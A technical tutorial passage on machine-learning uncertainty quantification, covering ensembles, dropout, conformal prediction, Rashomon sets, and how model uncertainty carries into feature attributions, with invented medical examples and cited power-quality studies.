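For a model with a million parameters, $H$ has a trillion entries. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) lists approximations that require less computation, and many practitioners apply the method only to the network's last layer. When they do, all the sampled models share the same earlier layers, so their explanations can differ only in how the last layer combines the features those layers extract.

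Monte Carlo dropout takes even less compute. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, and this method keeps doing so at prediction time, so 20 predictions for one patient come from 20 slightly different networks. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, warns that these networks are correlated, that the results depend on the dropout rate, and that the method underestimates uncertainty for unfamiliar inputs.

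A deep ensemble consists of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) describes ensembles as generally giving better uncertainty estimates than dropout, so they are a sensible default when there is enough compute for several training runs. If every network trains on the same patients, the ensemble's estimate omits the uncertainty that comes from which patients happened to be sampled. Training on resamples, as Caruana and colleagues did, would include it.

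With any of these methods, a common way to split the uncertainty uses entropy, $H(p)$, which is 1 bit for a 50% chance and 0 for a certainty. If model $m$ predicts $p_m$ and the average is $\bar p$, then:

$$\text{total}=H(\bar p),\qquad \text{aleatoric}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m),\qquad \text{epistemic}=\text{total}-\text{aleatoric}$$

The biopsy patient is equally likely to have a 0.3 or a 0.9 chance of disease. If half the models predict each value, the total uncertainty is 0.97 bits, of which 0.68 are aleatoric and 0.30 epistemic after rounding. If every model predicted 0.6, the total would still be 0.97 bits, but all of it would be aleatoric.

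### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction works with any finished model and returns a prediction set instead of a single answer. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the common "split" version:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled cases that the model did not train on, called calibration cases.
2. Give each one a score that is high when the model fits it badly, such as one minus the probability of the true class.
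3. Choose an error rate $\alpha$ and find the score in position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, counting up from the smallest. This is the cut-off.
4. For a new case, score every possible class and keep those at or below the cut-off.

Suppose there are 19 calibration cases and the error rate is 10%. Since $0.9\times20=18$, the cut-off is the 18th smallest score. Say that it is 0.82, and that the model gives a new patient these invented probabilities:

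| Diagnosis | Probability | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Bronchitis | 0.30 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Heart failure | 0.15 | 0.85 | No |

The guarantee requires the 19 old cases and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. The score of the new patient's true diagnosis is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 among the scores. It is among the lowest 18 at least 90% of the time, and whenever it is, the set contains the true diagnosis.

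This argument doesn't require an accurate model, although a poor one will usually produce larger sets. The number of calibration cases matters, however. With eight cases and a 10% error rate, the cutoff under this rule would be the ninth smallest score, but there are only eight scores, so the set has to include every class.

The 90% is an average over new patients and over the possible samples of calibration cases, so the coverage of a particular cut-off can be higher or lower. If no two scores are equal, the standard deviation of this coverage is about 6.5 percentage points with 19 calibration cases and about 0.7 with 1,999.

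Coverage can also differ between patients. Suppose 80% of patients have a common form of a disease and the rest have a rare form, and coverage is 95% for the common form and 70% for the rare one. Average coverage is $0.8\times95+0.2\times70=90\%$, so the guarantee holds even though the sets miss the truth in 30% of the rare cases. Hullman and colleagues point out that some applied papers wrongly describe such sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. No method can guarantee useful coverage for each individual without assumptions about the data's distribution.

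Exchangeability fails when patients or treatments change. Even when it holds, the guarantee covers only outcomes like those in the calibration records, so it would not reveal the asthma error.

A prediction set also doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. The two biopsy patients with a 60% chance of disease would get the same set, even though the free test can help only one of them. To get both guaranteed coverage and varied explanations, a practitioner can apply conformal prediction to an ensemble's average prediction and compute the explanations from its members.

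### Sets of equally good models

A different starting point is to ask which models would be acceptable at all. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, give the usual definition. Let $\mathcal H$ be the class of models under consideration, $L(h)$ the error of model $h$ on the data, and $h^*$ the model with the lowest error. The set of equally good models, also called the Rashomon set, is:

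$$\mathcal R(\epsilon)=\{h\in\mathcal H: L(h)\le L(h^*)+\epsilon\}$$

If the best model is wrong in 10% of cases and the tolerance $\epsilon$ is one percentage point, every model that is wrong in at most 11% belongs to the set. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviewed 80 papers and found that most formal definitions compare models only by loss. It proposes allowing several criteria at once, which suits a hospital that also wants, for example, equal error rates for men and women.

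Researchers can list the whole set of near-optimal models for small decision trees. For linear models with squared error, the set is an ellipsoid around the least-squares solution. For neural networks, researchers can only sample the set, usually by changing the random seed or the training algorithm. Unlike a posterior, the set does not assign probabilities to its models, so anyone who averages over it has to choose the weights, even if they choose equal ones.

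Acceptable models can disagree about a large share of individuals. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 models for each combination of five kinds of medical image and four network designs. The 50 models differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The share of test images on which they did not all agree ranged from 1.2%, for one design on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasound.

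Some of the disagreement behind the 50% figure probably comes from weaker models. The breast ultrasound data had only 156 test images, so the statistical test counted a wide range of models as equally good. The best model of that design was wrong on 7.1% of the test images, and one wrong on 17% would still have counted as its equal. Under a stricter test, which compares two models image by image, only 59% of the other models were indistinguishable from the best. The blood cell figure comes from a much larger test set and much more accurate models.

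Singh and Castillo found less disagreement in a study of a tool that Catalan prisons use to assess the risk of reoffending. They built 78 simple scoring models and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. Both figures describe the same predictions, so a report of disagreement should state which measure it uses and how many models it compares. The models' coefficients still varied widely, so people who got the same prediction from every model could have been given different reasons for it, depending on the model.

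The models in an ensemble can all agree on a wrong prediction. Lockfisch and colleagues built ensembles that made a prediction only when every member agreed. These were usually more accurate on the cases they did predict, but all the models made the same mistake on some X-rays.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) edits the predictions of good models where they conflict, often reducing the disagreement to almost nothing while keeping competitive accuracy. One optional step flips the label of any training case that strongly contradicts the models' average prediction. In the pneumonia data, that could relabel asthmatics who died as survivors, removing some of the few records that show the danger. It seems safer to measure disagreement before any such editing.

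### Check calibration and coverage

Each of these methods can fail, so its output needs checking on cases that played no part in training or in choosing the cut-off. For probabilities, the basic check groups cases with similar predictions and compares the average prediction in each group with the share of cases where the event happened. The same comparison should then be run within subgroups, as in this invented example where the model gives every patient a 10% risk:

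| | Patients | Deaths | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 800 | 60 | 7.5% |
| Hospital B | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Both | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The model looks perfectly calibrated overall but predicts only half the actual risk at hospital B. If the true risk were 10%, the observed death rate among 200 patients would have a standard error of about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a 10-point gap. With 20 patients and four deaths, the standard error would be nearly 7 points, and the same gap would be weak evidence of miscalibration. Every result for a small subgroup therefore needs a margin of error.

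For prediction sets, the check is coverage, which is how often the set contains the true answer, again overall and by subgroup. The check should also include the average set size, because a set that lists every class always contains the true answer but is useless. It is also worth checking coverage separately for sets with one class and sets with several, since a doctor is likely to rely most on a single answer.

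If a subgroup has poor coverage, the practitioner can calculate a separate cut-off for it. At an error rate of 10%, this takes at least nine calibration cases per subgroup, and many more for a stable result. Multicalibration adjusts probabilities so that they are calibrated in many overlapping subgroups at once, but Hullman and colleagues consider its data requirements impractical for many problems with more than a few classes.

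### Can epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty be separated?

Good calibration doesn't show that a model has separated the two kinds of uncertainty correctly. Two ensembles with the same average predictions will pass or fail the same calibration checks, even if one attributes most of the uncertainty to limited data and the other almost none.

Several results suggest that current methods separate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty badly. Mucsányi and colleagues compared 19 methods in 2024 and found rank correlations of at least 0.78 between the two estimates on standard benchmarks. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.91 for one model. *Position* (2025), a position paper on language model agents, cites evidence that aleatoric estimates detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones do, and concludes that an exact split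 is impossible.

However, the two kinds of uncertainty may really be highly correlated. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that a model may make most of its avoidable errors on ambiguous cases. Both kinds of uncertainty would then be high for the same patients. Judging the estimates therefore requires knowing the true amount of each kind.

In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) tested 17 methods on data with known aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They took the features from 13 real datasets and generated the outcomes themselves. The true aleatoric uncertainty had a correlation of 0.42 with the true epistemic uncertainty, measured as the spread of the functions that could have produced the data. The table shows how far the correlation between each method's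 estimates of the two was above or below the true correlation.

| Method | Epistemic uncertainty as spread | Epistemic uncertainty as spread plus the model's own error |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| Laplace approximation | −0.02 | +0.20 |
| NGBoost-NIG, a tree-based method | +0.58 | +0.71 |

By the first measure, the common methods' estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty are not much more correlated than the true values are. The team, which also includes Mucsányi, concludes that the problem is less severe than the 2024 results suggested. But the estimates can still be inaccurate. By the second measure, the rank correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty ranged from only 0.16 to 0.69 across the 17 methods. The study covers only numerical outcomes, not classes such as diagnoses.

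The second measure shows what the methods miss. Under squared error, it adds two parts:

$$\text{epistemic}=\operatorname{Var}\bigl(f(x)\mid D\bigr)+\bigl(\mathbb E[f(x)\mid D]-\hat y(x)\bigr)^2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the true average outcome for the case, which the data leave uncertain, and $\hat y(x)$ is the model's prediction. Suppose the plausible risks for a patient average 14% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the model predicts 8%. The first part, from the spread of plausible risks, is 3² = 9 squared points. The second, from the gap between their average and the prediction, is 6² = 36. An ensemble whose members all predict about 8% will miss the second, larger part. In Wizgall and colleagues' tests, every method tracked the spread better than it tracked the sum.

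Better model design may help separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains a different part of the model to estimate each. One part learns from prediction errors and the other from cases whose labels remain ambiguous. This substantially reduced the correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks without harming predictions.

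A deeper objection is that the definitions conflict. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, considers two situations. All the training data come from the first, where outcomes are coin flips. In the second, the outcome depends entirely on a hidden fact that cannot be learned from the first. The entropy formula classes all the uncertainty about the second situation as epistemic, yet more data from the first cannot reduce it, although a single observation from the second would remove it.

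The asthma problem has a similar structure, with intensive care as the first situation and home as the second. Young calls this uncertainty "mechanism-reducible", because reducing it requires a change in where the data come from. If a few asthmatics in the records had been treated at home, more records would eventually help. But if only one in 10,000 had been, a hospital would need tens of thousands of records to learn much. Young also proves that an ensemble's disagreement can fall to zero while this uncertainty remains. In other conditions, the disagreement reflects only the size of the random starting weights.

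An exact split of uncertainty that holds for every purpose therefore seems impossible. Paplhám and colleagues show that when a model may decline to predict, the type of uncertainty to use depends on the purpose. If the aim is to make as few errors as possible, the model should decline the cases with the highest total uncertainty, which requires no split. If the aim is to avoid only the errors that a better model would not make, it should decline the cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty.

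## Carry model uncertainty into feature attributions

Once a practitioner has a set of plausible models, they can compute the same explanation from each one and see how much it varies. A linear model is a good place to start because its attributions are easy to calculate by hand. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2024), in *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes*, take the attribution to feature $i$ to be its weight $w_i$ times the distance of its value $x_i$ from a baseline $\tilde x_i$, which is a reference case such as an average patient:

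$$a_i=w_i(x_i-\tilde x_i)$$

The attributions add up to the difference between the predictions for this case and for the baseline, a property known as completeness. If the posterior for the weights is normal, each attribution is normal too. Its standard deviation is the weight's standard deviation times the feature's distance from its baseline value.

### A firm prediction can rest on a loose explanation

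Here is an invented example with two features and a baseline of zero for both. The two weights are independent.

| | Weight: mean (sd) | Input | Contribution: mean (sd) | Chance that it is positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2 (0.5) | 1 | 2.0 (0.5) | over 99.9% |
| Feature 2 | 0.3 (0.6) | 2 | 0.6 (1.2) | 69% |
| Prediction | | | 2.6 (1.3) | 98% |

Because the weights are independent, the variances of the attributions add up: $0.25+1.44=1.69$, which gives the prediction a standard deviation of 1.3.

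Weights are often correlated, however. If two blood tests usually rise and fall together, the training data show their combined effect more clearly than their separate effects. A plausible model with a larger weight on one test then needs a smaller weight on the other. With a correlation of −0.8 between the weights, each attribution has the same standard deviation as before, but the errors partly cancel in the sum:

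$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{prediction})=0.25+1.44-2(0.8)(0.5)(1.2)=0.73$$

The prediction's standard deviation falls to about 0.85, which is less than the 1.2 for feature 2 alone. A doctor who saw an error bar only on the prediction would be right to trust the score more, but would have no reason to trust the feature attributions more. The ranking of the features becomes less certain, because errors that cancel in a sum add up in a difference. Feature 2 has a larger attribution than feature 1 in 19% of the plausible models when the weights are correlated, up from 14% when they are independent.

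The error bars also depend on the baseline. With a baseline of 1.5, feature 2 would have an attribution of 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.3. With a baseline of 2, both the attribution and its standard deviation would be zero, even though the weight would be just as uncertain. A display of attributions with error bars therefore needs to include the baseline.

### Three ways to calculate the spread

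A neural network has no single weight per feature, but the same reasoning applies. For a given case $x$, an attribution method turns each set of model parameters $\theta$ into a list of attributions $e(x,\theta)$, so a distribution over parameters leads to a distribution over attributions. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define this explanation distribution as the image of the posterior under the attribution method:

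$$Q_x(A)=q\bigl(\{\theta:e(x,\theta)\in A\}\bigr)$$

Here $q$ is the approximate posterior and $A$ is any set of explanations. If $A$ contains every explanation in which asthma lowers the risk, $Q_x(A)$ is the total posterior probability of the models that produce such explanations. The definition also covers deep ensembles if $q$ is the distribution of networks that random starting weights and training order would produce.

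First-order propagation treats the attributions as straight-line functions of the parameters near the fitted model:

1. Compute the attributions for the fitted model.
2. Change one parameter slightly, recompute the attributions, and divide each change by the size of the step. Do this for every parameter. The results form a matrix $J$, the Jacobian.
3. Combine $J$ with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the parameters: $\operatorname{Cov}(e)\approx J\Sigma J^{\top}$.

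In the two-feature example, raising the weight of feature 2 by 0.01 raises its attribution by 0.02, because the input is 2. With the correlated weights, the calculation is:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25&-0.24\\-0.24&0.36\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&-0.48\\-0.48&1.44\end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal contains the variances of the two attributions, and all four entries add up to the prediction's variance of 0.73. The result is exact because the model is linear. For a network, it is only as accurate as the straight-line approximation, and step 2 requires one extra explanation for every parameter. Automatic differentiation can reduce that computation.

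Monte Carlo propagation needs no such approximation:

1. Draw $S$ models from the posterior, or take the members of an ensemble.
2. Explain the same case with each model, and explain the same class each time, even if some models predict another.
3. Keep all $S$ lists of attributions and summarise them.

This takes $S$ times as long as a single explanation. In the example, the average attribution to feature 2 would have a standard error of 0.12 with 100 models but 0.54 with five, nearly as large as the attribution. With LIME or SHAP, the spread also includes the method's sampling noise, which has to be separated out.

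More draws cannot correct a poor posterior. Chen and colleagues prove a bound that keeps these two problems apart. For the average attribution to one feature, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\text{error}\le W_1(P_x,Q_x)+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2S}}$$

$P_x$ is the explanation distribution under the exact posterior, $W_1$ measures how far apart the two distributions are, and $C$ is the length of the attribution's range. With $C=1$, $S=100$ and $\delta=0.05$, the sampling term is 0.14, and quadrupling the number of models halves it. Drawing more models does not change the $W_1$ term, which can rarely be calculated because that requires the exact posterior.

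For Gaussian processes, Butler and colleagues avoid sampling altogether. Gaussian process regression puts a probability distribution on whole functions, so that the function's values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. For the attributions they use integrated gradients:

$$a_i=(x_i-\tilde x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(\tilde x+t(x-\tilde x)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The integral is the average slope of the function $F$ on the straight line from the baseline to the case. In a linear model the slope is $w_i$ everywhere, which gives the formula at the start. Differentiation and integration are linear operations, and linear operations on normal variables give normal variables. The attributions therefore follow a Gaussian process too, with exact formulas for their means and variances. Butler and colleagues report that these formulas are more accurate and need less computation than the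 approximations in current use. However, they apply only when the model is a Gaussian process, and most deployed models are not.

### Condense the distribution into something readable

Nobody can read a hundred lists of attributions at the bedside. The table shows five possible summaries, using feature 2 from the example.

| Summary | Feature 2 | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.6 | Models that disagree about the sign |
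| Standard deviation | 1.2 | Whether the models fall into separate groups |
| 5th to 95th percentile | −1.4 to 2.6 | How the attributions vary together |
| Chance that the sign of the mean is right | 69% | The size of the effect |
| Membership of the set of features that are positive in at least 90% of models | Not a member | How close a feature came to the cut-off |

A practical advantage of the mean is that, for some methods, a practitioner can explain the models one at a time without holding them all in memory. Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) prove in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* that for these methods, which include plain gradients and integrated gradients, the average explanation equals the explanation of the average prediction. This equality does not generally hold for LIME or for Grad-CAM, which weights a network's internal feature maps by their gradients, so the average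 of their explanations may not accurately explain the ensemble's prediction.

If half the models attribute +3 to a feature and the other half −3, the mean is 0, the same as for a feature that no model uses. Taking absolute values before averaging, as some heatmap studies do, gives 3, which also hides the conflict. The probability that the sign is right would be 50%, which reveals the conflict. This probability is easy to estimate as the share of sampled models that agree with the sign of the mean, but it depends on the posterior, so a bad posterior will give a bad estimate.

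The last row of the table is an agreement set, Chen and colleagues' term for the features whose attribution exceeds a chosen threshold in at least a chosen share of the models. A low share produces something close to a union map, which shows everything that at least some models rely on. A high share produces something close to an intersection map, which shows only what nearly all of them rely on. Bykov and colleagues propose both kinds of map for images. With a threshold of zero, feature 2 would appear in a union map but not in an intersection map.

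Percentiles need careful interpretation because each one describes a single feature. With correlated weights, the 5th percentiles of the two attributions are about 1.2 and −1.4, which add up to roughly −0.2, but the 5th percentile of the prediction is about 1.2. A map made entirely of 5th percentiles therefore doesn't describe the contributions to any pessimistic prediction, and probably doesn't match the explanation from any one plausible model.

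A small ensemble also gives a narrow range of attributions. If $S$ models and one more are exchangeable and no two attributions are equal, the extra model's attribution lies between the $k$-th and $\ell$-th smallest of the $S$ values with probability $(\ell-k)/(S+1)$. The full range of a five-member ensemble would contain a sixth member's attribution only $4/6=67\%$ of the time, so it would not be a 90% interval even if the members were exact draws from the posterior.

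Another option is to group similar explanations and show the average of each group. Bykov and colleagues did this for a picture of trousers and found seven groups among the explanations from a single network with dropout. The group averages show alternatives that an overall mean would blend together, but the number of groups can depend on the clustering method and its settings.

### Bayesian relevance maps

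*How Much Can I Trust You?* (Bykov, Müller and colleagues, 2020) introduced percentile maps for neural networks, using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the network's output score backwards, layer by layer. In the basic version, each unit divides its score among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed, until the score reaches the pixels. The Bayesian version repeats this for many sampled networks and takes a percentile of the scores at each pixel. If the 5th percentile is positive, the pixel counted in favour of the class in 95% of the explanations.

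In their best-known picture, a network correctly recognises a castle, and standard LRP also gives positive relevance to a lamppost in front of it. In the 5th-percentile map, the castle stays positive but the lamppost becomes negative. This explanation is more cautious, but the change shows that the sampled networks disagreed about the lamppost, not that the network ignored it. A reader who sees only the 5th-percentile map cannot tell which of the two happened.

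To test the maps, the team removed pixels in order of relevance and recorded how quickly the score for the correct class fell. They did this for 1,000 handwritten digits and for 300 photographs from ten classes, with 100 sampled networks per photograph. On both datasets, removing the top pixels in the 5th-percentile map lowered the score faster than removing those in the standard LRP map, especially over roughly the first 12% of pixels. The 50th-percentile map behaved much like the standard one.

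This is decent evidence that ignoring inconsistent pixels removes noise from a heatmap. It provides little evidence about whether the percentiles are right, because the test measures which pixels matter to the network, not how much explanations would vary under the true posterior. All the sampled networks came from Monte Carlo dropout, so they were closely related. A demonstration on lung cancer tissue looks sensible, but the team used only one slide and judged the result by eye.

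### When first-order and sampled estimates disagree

First-order propagation and Monte Carlo should give similar answers when uncertainty is small. Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, checked this with a small classifier for handwritten digits (MNIST) and a small regression network on car data (Auto MPG). They added independent normal noise to either the inputs or the weights, with standard deviations from 0.000001 to 0.5, and averaged the results over ten cases from each dataset.

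They compared five attribution methods. Saliency uses the gradient of the output with respect to each input, and gradient-times-input multiplies that gradient by the input. Guided backpropagation is a filtered version of the gradient. The other two were integrated gradients and occlusion, which blanks out part of the input and records how the output changes. To compare the methods on one scale, they defined the mean uncertainty in the explanation:

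$$\text{MUE}=\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_e)}{m\,\lVert e\rVert^2}$$

The trace $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_e)$ is the sum of the variances of the $m$ attributions, and $\lVert e\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared attributions from the undisturbed model. In the two-feature example, the measure is $1.69/(2\times4.36)\approx0.19$. It is still 0.19 when the weights have a correlation of −0.8, because the trace leaves out covariances. The measure can therefore rank methods by their overall spread, but it cannot show when a prediction is fairly certain and its attributions are not.

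With noise in the weights, the two estimates agreed for every method on both datasets. With noise in the inputs, the results fell into three patterns:

| Method | Auto MPG | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | The estimates agree | The estimates agree |
| Gradient-times-input, integrated gradients | The estimates agree | Plateau |
| Saliency, guided backpropagation | Stuck at zero | Plateau |

"Stuck at zero" means that small amounts of noise in the inputs did not change the explanation, and the first-order estimate was also zero. The likely cause is the ReLU, a unit that outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged. A network of ReLUs is made of flat pieces joined at creases, and the gradient is constant on each piece, so moving the input slightly doesn't change it. Zero uncertainty here reflects the shape of the network and is not evidence that the explanation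 is right.

On a plateau, the sampled explanations kept varying by the same amount however small the noise became, while the first-order estimate shrank towards zero. A single ReLU shows how this could happen. If its input is exactly zero, noise of any size makes the slope 0 half of the time and 1 the other half, so the slope's standard deviation is always 0.5. When Chiaburu and colleagues removed the ReLU from the image classifier, the plateaus disappeared. Gradient-times-input and integrated gradients then behaved as the first-order estimate predicted, and the other two gradient methods gave zero.

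The agreement under weight noise offers limited reassurance because Chiaburu and colleagues changed only the last layer's weights, 64 in the regression network and 640 in the classifier. The regression output is a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract, so its gradient and the change in output that occlusion measures are both linear in those weights. First-order propagation was therefore almost bound to work. The study didn't test changes to weights in earlier layers, which can move the creases where a straight-line approximation fails. The noise was also independent with equal variance, whereas the uncertainties in real posteriors are unequal and correlated.

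First-order propagation therefore seems reasonable for a last-layer Laplace approximation, preferably after checking a few cases against Monte Carlo. Monte Carlo is safer for uncertainty in the whole network.

### Two tests where the right answer is known

Nobody knows the correct heatmap for most images, so it is hard to tell whether averaging over models improves an explanation. This problem can be avoided in power engineering, where a voltage signal should be a clean wave and software can generate waves with a known disturbance at a known place, such as a sag (a drop in voltage) or a swell (a rise). A classifier has to name the type of disturbance, and a good explanation should highlight the disturbed part of the signal.

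Chen and colleagues used this setting to test their framework on 7,500 signals with 15 types of disturbance. They combined a small convolutional network with a five-member ensemble, a Laplace approximation and Monte Carlo dropout. One of their scores compares the points in the true disturbance with the same number of top-ranked points, and divides the number of points in both sets by the number in either. Another is the share of total relevance that falls inside the disturbance. For eight types, the disturbance fills most of the signal and nearly every method has an overlap score of 0.997, so the other seven are more informative.

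On those seven, the average overlap for occlusion rose from 0.257 with a single network to 0.299 with the ensemble's mean explanation, a gain of 0.042 (95% interval 0.035 to 0.049). The gain was largest for swells, where overlap rose from 0.618 to 0.773, but the ensemble did worse on interruptions and oscillatory transients. The share of relevance inside the disturbance fell from 0.173 to 0.147 with the ensemble, so whether the ensemble helped depends on the score.

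The choice of attribution method mattered more than the choice of posterior. With the ensemble fixed, overlap on the seven types ranged from 0.196 for Grad-CAM to 0.300 for occlusion, but LIME placed the largest share of relevance inside the disturbance. Averaging did not make the explanations robust to noise. When the team added noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the ensemble's mean explanations for the seven types had a correlation of only 0.11 with those for the clean signals.

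*Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026) reports a similar test with a larger network and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The table compares the overlap in the two studies across all 15 types, using occlusion and the mean explanation in both.

| | Small network, noisy signals | Larger network, clean signals |
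|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.651 | 0.718 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.671 | 0.699 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.652 | 0.700 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.649 | 0.688 |

With the larger network, every averaged map scored worse than the single network's map. Percentile maps from the Laplace approximation did better. The 5th-percentile map raised the share of relevance inside the disturbance from 0.671 to 0.691 but reduced overlap somewhat, while the 25th-percentile map raised the share to 0.685 without reducing overlap. No summary of the ensemble or of dropout matched the single network on either score.

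The second paper attributes the reversal partly to the network and partly to its use of percentiles instead of means. The table is evidence against the percentile explanation, because the ensemble also fell below the single network with means. The two studies used different networks, signal noise and occlusion settings, and neither isolates the effects of these differences. The intervals and significance tests rest on five sets of test signals, so they do not show how the results would change if the teams retrained their networks.

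The paper's other explanation is more convincing. Samples from a Laplace approximation stay close to the deployed network, so their attribution maps tend to highlight the same places, and taking a low percentile across the maps removes the stray points. Members of an ensemble may rely on different parts of the signal, so averaging their maps blurs the result. But if equally accurate networks use different evidence, the blur is informative. An engineer may prefer Laplace for finding out what the deployed network responded to, but needs an ensemble to find out whether a retrained network would rely on the same evidence, even if the ensemble's average map looks worse.

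The Laplace results may also make explanations look too certain. Both papers store only a variance for each weight, with no correlations, and then rescale these variances so that the spread of the sampled networks' predictions looks about right. In the two-feature example, the true standard deviation of the prediction is 0.85, but independent weights give 1.3, so this rescaling would shrink every standard deviation by about a third. The standard deviation for feature 2 would fall from 1.2 to 0.79, and the apparent chance that its sign is right would rise from 69% to 78%. Nobody has measured how large this effect is in the power-quality networks.

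The spread of the explanations carried some information that the predictions lacked. In the study with the larger network, Chen and colleagues tried to distinguish ordinary synthetic signals from 104 stretches of real recordings. The average width of the 5th-to-95th-percentile band separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the entropy of the prediction. For synthetic signals at the wrong frequency, entropy did much better, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.80, while the band was close to guessing. With added noise at 10 dB, accuracy fell from 98% to 12% but the band widened only from 0.117 to 0.155, so its width alone would be a weak warning sign.

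Explaining one signal with 100 sampled networks took 7,400 runs of the classifier and 12.8 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 0.13 seconds for a single network. Using ten networks took 1.3 seconds and gave almost the same localisation scores. That may be fast enough for a clinician or engineer who looks at one case at a time, but ten samples are too few to estimate a 5th percentile.

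### Attribute the uncertainty itself

An uncertainty attribution can rank features differently from an ordinary attribution. With independent weights, feature 2 contributes $0.6/2.6=23\%$ of the prediction but $1.44/1.69=85\%$ of its variance.

One way to calculate such shares uses the covariance between an attribution and the prediction across an ensemble:

1. Compute attributions for the same case and baseline from every model, with a method that satisfies completeness, such as integrated gradients.
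2. For each feature, calculate the covariance across models between its attribution $a_i$ and the total $F=\sum_i a_i$.
3. Divide by the variance of $F$.

The shares always add up to 100%, because $\operatorname{Var}(F)=\sum_i\operatorname{Cov}(a_i,F)$. With correlated weights, though, some can be negative:

| | Share of the prediction | Share of variance, independent weights | Share of variance, correlation −0.8 |
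|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 77% | 15% | −32% |
| Feature 2 | 23% | 85% | 132% |

Feature 1 has a negative share because its errors tend to offset those of feature 2. The arithmetic is correct, but few doctors would know how to interpret "−32% of the uncertainty". It might be clearer to tell them that the model cannot separate the effects of the two tests.

Gradient-based methods need no attributions from the individual models. They treat the uncertainty as an output in its own right, $u(x)$, and explain it as they would explain a prediction. If $u$ is the variance of the predictions $f_m(x)$ from $M$ models with average $\bar f(x)$, its gradient is:

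$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial x_i}=\frac{2}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(f_m(x)-\bar f(x)\bigr)\frac{\partial f_m(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient is large when the models with the highest predictions also respond most strongly to the feature. In the example with independent weights, it is 0.5 for feature 1 and 1.44 for feature 2. These numbers measure how fast the variance would rise if the input rose slightly, and are not shares of the variance. Applying integrated gradients to $u$ does give shares, and in a linear model they equal the covariance shares in the table, including the negative one. In a network the two methods can differ, because the size of the models' disagreement may change in a complicated way between the baseline and the case.

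The same approach works with entropy, so a practitioner can explain total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately, as far as the model can separate them. For explanations across many cases, Chen and colleagues point to Wood and colleagues' work on entropy-based permutation importance. Permutation methods shuffle one feature's values between cases and measure how much the result changes.

These calculations account only for uncertainty in the difference from the baseline. If the models already disagree about the baseline case, for instance because their intercepts differ, the display needs a separate entry for that disagreement. The shares also need separate tests before anyone relies on them.

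Knowing that a feature accounts for a large share of the variance also doesn't tell us how to reduce it. In the two-feature example, both inputs are known exactly, so repeating the test for feature 2 would change nothing. The uncertainty is in the weight, and collecting more training cases in which feature 2 varies while feature 1 stays about the same would reduce it.

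## Separate the explanation method's own noise

Explaining each plausible model once with LIME or SHAP mixes two kinds of variation, because the models differ and so do repeated runs on the same model. A LIME run has four steps:

1. Generate many altered copies of the case, called perturbations.
2. Get the model's prediction for each one.
3. Give more weight to perturbations that are closer to the case.
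4. Fit a simple linear model, called a surrogate, to these predictions and report its coefficients as the explanation.

Each run draws new perturbations, so it fits a slightly different surrogate. KernelSHAP, the sampling version of SHAP, also fits a weighted linear regression, but it perturbs the input by keeping some features and treating the rest as absent. With 20 features there are over a million combinations, so it usually samples a small share.

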